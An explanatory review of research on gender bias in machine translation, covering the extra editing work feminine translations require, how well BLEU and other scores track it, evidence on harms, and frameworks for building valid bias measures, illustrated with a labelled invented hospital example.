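The study simulated a situation in which someone needs a text about themselves, such as a CV, translated. Google Translate translated English sentences into Italian, Spanish or German. Each participant corrected about 15 translations to refer to women and about 15 others to refer to men, fixing other mistakes only where necessary. No participant corrected the same translation for both genders or knew the purpose of the study beforehand.

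The texts came from the tests by Currey and colleagues and by Bentivogli and colleagues. One set of Wikipedia sentences did not specify the person's gender ("Hatoyama worked as assistant professor"), and another did ("She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore", with a matching "he" version). In the third set, TED speakers talked about themselves ("I immediately began to doubt myself"). Seventy-four participants were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students with fairly good English.

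The table gives totals for 250 sentences in each gender.

| Texts and participants | Time, women | Time, men | Edits per 100 words, women | Edits per 100 words, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated, Italian, professionals | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| TED speakers, Italian, professionals | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Gender open, Italian, professionals | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
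| Gender open, Spanish, professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Gender open, German, professionals | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Gender open, Italian, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long to edit as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. Savoldi and colleagues report four times as many, which is closer to the average of the six separate ratios. The gap was smallest where the English stated the gender, but even there professionals changed 142 of the feminine translations and 83 of the masculine ones.

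In the study by Savoldi and colleagues, students and professionals both spent about 100 extra minutes on the feminine versions of the same texts, or 24 seconds per sentence. The paper reports that the gap was much wider among students, for whom the feminine versions took 330% longer, compared with 178% for professionals. The students' percentage is higher because they ignored most other faults and so spent less time on the masculine versions.

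The recorded times also exaggerate the ratio between the two genders, because sentences that needed no correction counted as zero seconds even though someone had to read them. Professionals left 180 of the 250 masculine Italian translations in the open-gender set unchanged, but only seven of the feminine ones. If checking each unchanged sentence took ten seconds, the ratio of feminine to masculine times would fall from 2.8 to 1.8, and the feminine versions would still require substantial extra work.

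### Who pays for the extra work?

Savoldi and colleagues estimated the cost of editing for the three Italian sets that professionals corrected, which averaged 5,629 English words. Some agencies pay by the amount of editing. One published scheme pays 35% of the full translation rate for a text that needs up to 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% for one that needs 10 to 20. The masculine versions averaged 4.6 edits per 100 words and the feminine ones 10.9. At a full rate of €0.09 per word, a customer would pay €177.30 for the masculine text and €202.63 for the feminine one.

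That 14% difference depends heavily on where the price bands fall. If the feminine text had needed one fewer edit per 100 words, it would have cost the same as the masculine text.

Other agencies pay a fixed rate per word, so the customer pays €177.30 either way and the translator does the extra editing for no extra pay. Dividing the fee by the recorded editing time gives about €116 an hour for the masculine versions and €65 for the feminine ones.

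### Did automatic scores track the work?

The researchers also scored each translation with BLEU, once against a feminine human translation and once against a masculine one, and used the difference as a measure of bias. For single sentences, this difference correlated at −0.19 with the difference in edits and −0.18 with the difference in time. The negative sign is expected, since a higher BLEU score should mean less to correct. But the BLEU difference accounts for less than 4% of the variation in extra edits. COMET did no better, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.17.

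BLEU gaps and extra edits agree better when compared across whole sets of sentences. The BLEU gap was 2.0 points when the English stated the gender, 6.4 for the TED speakers, and between 9.2 and 11.0 for the Wikipedia sentences that left gender open. Professionals corrected five of the sets, and ranking these by BLEU gap and by extra edits gives a rank correlation of 0.7. The scores showed roughly which texts would need more editing for women, but not how much more. In Spanish, for example, the BLEU score was 20% lower for the feminine, while the number of edits was 158% higher.

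The study used only Google Translate, so it cannot show whether the system with the better bias score would save women more work, which anyone choosing a system needs to know. It also did not test WinoMT accuracy or a count of wrongly gendered words. Either might predict editing effort better than BLEU, which also penalises wording unrelated to gender.

### Newer systems and missing users

No replication with newer systems seems to have appeared. Savoldi and colleagues left out chatbots because, in 2024, most people still used conventional systems for translation. An LLM could cut the work considerably if the user told it that the text was about a woman, but the user would have to know that the problem exists.

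Without such an instruction, the masculine default would probably still create extra work. In *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025) examined how 21 systems from the field's 2024 competition, including LLMs, translated sentences such as "I think I'm talented" into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. When the surrounding text no longer revealed the speaker's gender, most systems used more masculine adjectives. The share of neutral translations changed by no more than three percentage points in any system. The tests by Manna and colleagues showed that clues in the text may not be enough either.

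Few other studies have involved users. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers and found 40 that used people to assess bias. In 27 of these, the people, often linguists, only checked translations. Twelve surveyed groups that the bias might affect, and one brought such groups into the research itself.

The field has also studied a narrow range of people and languages. English–German appears in 58 of the papers, English–French in 47 and English–Spanish in 46, while most other language pairs appear once or twice. Of the papers, 105 treat gender as binary, and only five consider how it combines with another characteristic, such as sexual orientation. To show why such combinations matter, the reviewers use the sentence "The girl met with her partner". In August 2024, DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini all made the partner male in Italian, German and French. The partner was usually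 male in "The boy met with his partner" too, so the masculine default may explain much of this. Even so, a woman writing about her girlfriend would have an extra word to correct.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Editing time measures harm only to people who notice an error and can fix it. A woman who cannot read Italian may send out a masculine translation of her CV without correcting it. *What the Harm?* would count this as no effort, although the result is worse for her than if she had found the error.

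Readers who don't know the source language are in a similar position. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. They saw Spanish messages with English translations and had to choose the picture that matched each message. One message said the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs". The correct picture showed a floor with writing on it, and the wrong one showed a wall of sticky notes.

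Visitors who knew no Spanish noticed none of the types of error, not even clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but missed changes of meaning. Neither group's confidence differed significantly between types of error. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but visitors with good Spanish were not misled.

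None of these errors involved gender, but a wrong gender should be at least as hard to notice, because "He is an engineer" is fluent English and gives no sign that the Hungarian original left gender open. The museum visitors also learned after each choice whether they had been right, but someone reading about an engineer may never find out if the translation was wrong.

A translation can harm the person it describes even if it does not mislead the reader. *What the Harm?* has no data on non-binary people, because their preferred forms are not standardised and participants would have differed in how well they knew them. Dawkins and colleagues cite a user study by Dev and colleagues that found misgendering particularly harmful to non-binary people. The number of edits cannot measure that harm, because changing one pronoun takes the same few seconds whether the mistake is a minor annoyance or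 the latest of many.

Reading only about men in a profession may also cause harm. The decade review cites research in which masculine job titles reinforced stereotypes and affected women's success in those jobs. That research concerns language in general, and a translation system's effect would depend on how much translated text people read and what else they read about those professions.

### Do stereotyped errors change beliefs or feelings?

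The closest experiments on machine errors use pictures. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically linked to men or women. Only 13 objects, including handbags and ties, were judged stereotypical by more than half of those asked. Nobody judged keyboards stereotypical, although earlier researchers had treated them as stereotypically linked to men.

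The main experiment showed 600 people an imitation of a phone's photo search. In one condition the software wrongly found ovens in pictures of women, in another it wrongly found them in pictures of men, and in a third it made a neutral mistake, such as finding bowls in pictures of women. Participants then labelled and described images and answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the conditions.

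This result does not rule out small effects. With about 200 people in each condition, an experiment will miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time, and more often after such an adjustment. Participants also saw the errors in a single session and had long known the stereotype about women and kitchens. Wang and colleagues think long-term studies would better detect changes in belief.

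Errors that match a stereotype can affect how people feel. In one study, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that matched a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral ones, while men's ratings differed by only 0.18, which could be chance. A larger study asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them. Women again reacted more strongly to errors that matched a stereotype than to errors that went against one, while men reacted more strongly to errors that went against one. Both women and men found errors such as seeing lipstick on a man worse than seeing it on a woman, and this difference was larger for men.

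The results on feelings apply best to translation users who notice an error, such as a woman who finds that her biography calls her a nurse instead of a doctor. They are weak evidence about readers who do not notice one. For those readers, a change in belief is the more likely harm. The photo experiment may underestimate that harm, because someone looking at the photo can see that there is no oven, while someone reading "he is an engineer" has no reason to doubt it. But it could also overestimate the harm, because a pronoun is easier to overlook than a page of pictures.

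Earlier experiments with image searches for occupations are closer to the masculine default in translation, because the results as a whole were skewed towards one gender. Wang and colleagues summarise these experiments as showing that biased results slightly changed people's estimates of how many women do a job and reduced their sense of belonging. However, a page of search results shows the whole imbalance at once, while someone reading translations usually reads about one engineer at a time.

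### Must a harm have a measurable effect?

Some researchers place representational harm in the output itself. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from the philosophical idea that people do things by speaking. Somebody who asks "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, which may lead someone to pass it. They likewise treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group as things a system does, which can then affect what people believe and feel. But in their view, such an output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, before anybody's beliefs have changed.

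Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that the harm consists of changes in people's thoughts and feelings, such as considering fewer careers or feeling more stress. They would measure these changes with questionnaires that psychologists have tested. In their view, a negative association in a system's output is not always wrong. For example, describing less-educated people as less creditworthy may be accurate and could help governments design better policies.

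When the source states a person's gender, a translation error can wrong that person without any measurable effect. If a translation turns a woman surgeon into a man, it misrepresents her even if she never finds out and no reader changes their mind about surgeons. A false statement in a job reference is similarly wrong even if the applicant gets the job. A researcher defending this view needs an argument for why the output wrongs somebody, knowledge of how society treats that person's group, and evidence that independent judges can agree on which outputs are wrongs of this kind.

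The argument is harder to make when the source leaves gender open, because the bias is then a pattern across many translations. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is designed to identify particular behaviours and would need to be adapted to cover differences in how often they occur. Counting masculine forms also doesn't measure how severe the harm is. A fall in the masculine share from 90% to 80% might or might not affect girls' career plans.

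Anyone who claims that a bias score predicts an effect on people's beliefs or choices needs to vary the score and see whether the effect follows. Researchers could randomly assign people to read translations with different shares of women over several months, then compare their beliefs and choices. They would need very large samples to detect effects that are tiny for each person but, as Chien and Danks point out, can add up. If masculine wording in a job advert put off one woman in 200, an experiment with 600 people would almost certainly miss it, but an advert that reached 100,000 women would lose 500 applicants.

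Even a score that perfectly predicted people's reactions would not settle which errors to fix first. Developers who followed men's ratings in the photo studies would worry more about lipstick on men than on women. Wang and colleagues suspect that these reactions partly reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people. They argue for giving the reactions less weight, which is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the ratings.

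## How would a measure of gender bias in translation be built from the concept up?

Researchers built many bias scores from sentences they already had and left the concept behind them vague. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose starting from the concept instead. They adapt a 2001 scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to generative AI.

### Four levels

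The scheme begins with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term. Researchers narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that states what to look for and how to combine the observations. They then build a measurement instrument, such as annotation rules, a classifier or a scoring formula, and apply it to data to produce the measurements.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, a researcher might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people, and list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. A text's score is the number of times these patterns occur. The instrument could be a team of annotators with written guidelines.

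According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers usually go from the background concept to an instrument without defining the concept in between. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for example, came with only a general description of stereotypes. The crowdworkers who wrote and checked the items had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have disagreed with one another.

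A written definition lets people who can't read code take part in the argument. In the example, disabled people might object that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". A written definition also makes faults easier to trace. If two instruments use the same definition and disagree, at least one is faulty. If they use different definitions, the disagreement may come from the definitions, the instruments or both.

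### An illustration: a hospital's letters

Suppose a hospital uses software to translate English letters about its staff and patients into Spanish, and wants to know whether the translations are biased. All the details and figures here are invented.

| Level | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Gender bias in the letters, which could mean women doctors turned into men, clumsier letters for women, or no suitable forms for non-binary people |
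| Systematised concept | Misgendering of people whose gender the English letter states, and the difference in its rate between women and men |
| Instrument | Annotation rules, two bilingual annotators and a scoring formula |
| Measurements | 8% of women and 2% of men misgendered |

The hospital chooses one harm to measure, which is describing people to themselves and their colleagues as the wrong gender. It counts a person as misgendered if the English letter identifies them as a woman or a man and at least one Spanish word referring to them marks the other gender. Before settling on this definition, the hospital shows it to patients, staff and translators. Somebody may point out that it leaves out non-binary people, for whom the hospital needs a separate definition and score.

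Next, the hospital must decide which letters the score should describe. Wallach and colleagues stress that this choice depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults might pick difficult letters. The hospital wants to know what usually happens to people, so it draws 600 letters at random from all those it translated in a year. The annotators follow three rules.

1. In the English letter, mark each person and any gender that words such as "she", "Mr" or "mother" give them. A first name alone does not count.
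2. In the Spanish letter, mark the words that refer to that person and show gender, such as *la doctora* or *ingresada* (admitted). Ignore nouns whose gender is fixed, such as *la persona* and *la víctima*, and any words that agree with them.
3. Record the person as misgendered if any marked word has the wrong gender.

The letters mention 600 women and 400 men whose gender is stated. The annotators find that the translations misgender 48 of the women (8%) and eight of the men (2%), a gap of six percentage points. The margin of error is about 2.6 points, or somewhat more because the same doctors appear in several letters.

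The hospital justifies the measure by claiming that people mind these errors, which may not be true. To test this, it asks Spanish-speaking patients and staff to read letters about themselves and underline anything that describes them wrongly. It doesn't tell them that the study is about gender. If the people the annotators recorded as misgendered underline gendered words no more often than the others do, the score does not measure the harm that the hospital chose.

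### A real set of rules

*ConGA* gives rules of this kind for translation from English into Italian. In the English text, an annotator labels each reference to a person as feminine, masculine or ambiguous. In the Italian, the annotator labels only words that show gender, so *reattive* (overreacting, feminine) gets a label but *sensibili* (sensitive), which has the same form for both genders, does not. Numbers link each labelled Italian word to the matching reference in the English text. Names count as ambiguous unless they belong to a public figure whose gender the annotator can verify. Masculine forms count as masculine even where a speaker might intend them as generic.

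The researchers applied the rules to sentences from TED talks that TowerInstruct and mBART had translated. The English sentences had 909 ambiguous, 356 masculine and 294 feminine labels. The table covers only references that the researchers could match to a gendered Italian word.

| | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine references that became masculine | 8 of 112 (7%) | 25 of 113 (22%) |
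| Masculine references that became feminine | 0 of 173 | 2 of 167 (1%) |
| Ambiguous references that became masculine | 215 of 250 (86%) | 221 of 250 (88%) |

*ConGA* calls the first two rows errors and the imbalance in the third row bias. This separation is useful because the two systems differ clearly in how often they mistranslate a stated "she" but hardly at all in their default.

The summary scores in the paper are harder to interpret. TowerInstruct's recall for the feminine is only 35.4%, but 182 of the 190 missed cases had no matching gendered word in the Italian, often because Italian speakers leave out pronouns. The score therefore falls even when the translation has no gendered word that could be wrong.

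One linguist did the labelling, so there is no figure for how often two people would agree. In one of the difficult cases, TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *il bravo* for "nice", although both describe the same person. The hospital's rules count this mixture as misgendering whenever the letter states the person's gender, but another team might reasonably give it half a point.

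### How 445 benchmarks compare

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks take such steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, which left 445 that introduced a benchmark.

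Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the test items came from data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell a real difference from chance.

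Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard was lenient, and a paper met it if the researchers suggested that their design captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of another benchmark for a similar ability.

These percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

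Bean and colleagues turned the findings into a checklist with eight parts:

- define the phenomenon
- measure nothing else
- choose representative items
- admit the limits of reused data
- prepare for test items leaking into training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, but they want benchmark authors to publish the completed list and explain any omissions. WinoMT would have gained most from the fourth item, because its makers reused the sentences of two older datasets, along with their faults.

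### Borrowing from psychological testing

Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, worry less about definitions. They think bias researchers who state their assumptions can make progress without agreeing on what bias is, as psychologists have done with intelligence. They concentrate on bias inside a language model, and hope that measuring it could help predict the model's behaviour in new uses.

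Their most practical advice is to check reliability. If the hospital were comparing five translation systems, it could split its letters into two random halves and check whether both gave similar results. A statistic called Cronbach's alpha roughly averages the agreement over all possible splits. High agreement isn't enough, though, because the halves would also agree perfectly if the test were 600 copies of one letter.

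They also warn against reading too much into the size of a score. If an arithmetic test asks children to calculate 8!, 9! and 10!, a child who gets two right isn't twice as good at arithmetic as a child who gets one right. The test also can't distinguish average pupils from weak ones, because they will all score zero. Similarly, a bias test made up of very difficult sentences could distinguish among the best systems but not among the others.

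Item response theory, a method from educational testing, addresses this by estimating how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. In *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement*, Bachmann, van der Wal and colleagues (2024) recommend using it to find items in bias benchmarks that should be rewritten or removed. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes its systematic use for analysing bias as "still nascent". The method also needs many test-takers, and it is harder to find several hundred translation systems that differ in meaningful ways than to recruit several hundred people, as psychologists routinely do.

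### Defining unfairness before measuring it

Even a reliable count of errors does not show which differences between groups are unfair. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, take a definition from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. It requires that

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is a harm or benefit, and F is its distribution. The letters s and s′ stand for groups that differ in something morally arbitrary, such as gender, and d stands for whatever justifies different treatment, such as need. People with the same d should face the same chances of harm, whichever group they belong to.

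In the hospital, the harm is misgendering and the arbitrary factor is gender. Choosing d is harder. Suppose that every gendered Spanish word has a 1% chance of being wrong, for women and men alike, but that a typical letter uses eight such words about a woman and four about a man. About 8% of women and 4% of men will be misgendered. A developer might argue that d should include the number of gendered words, which would make the system fair because women and men with equally many words face equal risks. A patient might argue that d should leave it out, in which case women face twice the risk for no good reason.

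Truong and colleagues used the definition to analyze three existing measures of stereotyping in generated text. One compares how positive a model's sentences are when the prompt mentions different groups, including occupations. None of the three sets a threshold for an acceptable result or allows for any factor that would justify a difference, although a story about a janitor's day might reasonably differ in mood from one about an office worker's. Truong and colleagues' framework requires designers to fill in all three parts of the formula, though they acknowledge that it doesn't settle what belongs in each.

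### Estimating validity from many benchmarks

A more statistical proposal is to treat every benchmark as a flawed measure and look for what many of them have in common. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks using factor analysis, a standard method from psychology that explains scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it partly tracked the models' size. Kearns therefore added size to the statistical model as a cause of the abilities. The largest factor then accounted for 41%, and the next two for 36% and 14%.

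Kearns tested the new method by leaving out each task in turn and predicting scores on it from the estimated abilities. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

The thesis is about abilities rather than bias, but translation has a similar problem. Systems that translate better overall often handle gender better too, so a factor found across several bias tests might mostly reflect general translation quality unless researchers account for that quality. Even if they do, the method finds whatever the tests have in common, including shared mistakes.

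### Objections

Building a measure this way takes time and money. If an annotator needs ten minutes per letter, the hospital's 600 letters take 100 hours, or 200 if both annotators read everything, while a script can score WinoMT without annotators. Wallach and colleagues reply that researchers who already think about their assumptions will find it easy to write them down, and that the framework doesn't require consulting social scientists, although doing so is wise when the stakes are high. This addresses the work of defining the concept but not the work of annotation. Bean and colleagues offer a partial remedy, since a small, well-chosen set of items can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run.

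Measures from the social sciences can also be flawed. WEAT's creators supported their test of word embeddings by showing that its results resembled those of the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's biases from how they respond to paired words and pictures. But psychologists dispute what that test measures, and van der Wal and colleagues point out that doubts about a standard weaken the case for anything validated against it. This is a stronger objection to borrowing psychologists' scales than to borrowing their habit of checking scales, which is how these doubts came to light. Wallach and colleagues also warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people.

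The people affected may never agree on a definition. Some Spanish speakers call a woman doctor *la médica* and others *la médico*, so a noun that one patient reads as an error looks normal to another. The hospital can score the letters under both definitions. If both favour the same system, the dispute doesn't affect which one it buys. If they don't, someone has to choose a definition, and writing it down at least shows which one they chose. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest a similar approach to bias in general, in which the parts that most researchers accept are scored separately and each researcher combines the scores as they see fit.

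Even a better measure can become a target. Bean and colleagues describe how this happens without cheating. Developers keep the techniques that raise the score on a popular benchmark, and over time their systems become suited to that benchmark. Keeping some items secret helps, and the hospital can draw new letters every year, but a supplier could still exploit the measure's definition. A system could avoid misgendering by writing *el equipo médico* (the medical team) instead of *la doctora*, and the patient would no longer know who had treated her. The hospital would need a second score for missing information.

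There is little direct evidence that the approach produces better measures. Wallach and colleagues argue from examples and say that their framework is "not a panacea". Bean and colleagues counted weaknesses in benchmarks but did not test whether benchmarks that meet more of their checklist predict anything better. Kearns ran a comparison and found an improvement, but it could be due to chance.

The best support for starting from the concept comes from outside language technology. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a hospital algorithm whose racial bias shrank sharply when the manufacturer had it predict something other than cost alone. Nobody involved used the four levels, but the improvement came from asking what the number was supposed to measure. A fair test in translation would give two teams the same letters and budget but have only one team start with a written definition. It would then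 compare how well each team's score predicted the errors that patients and staff underline.
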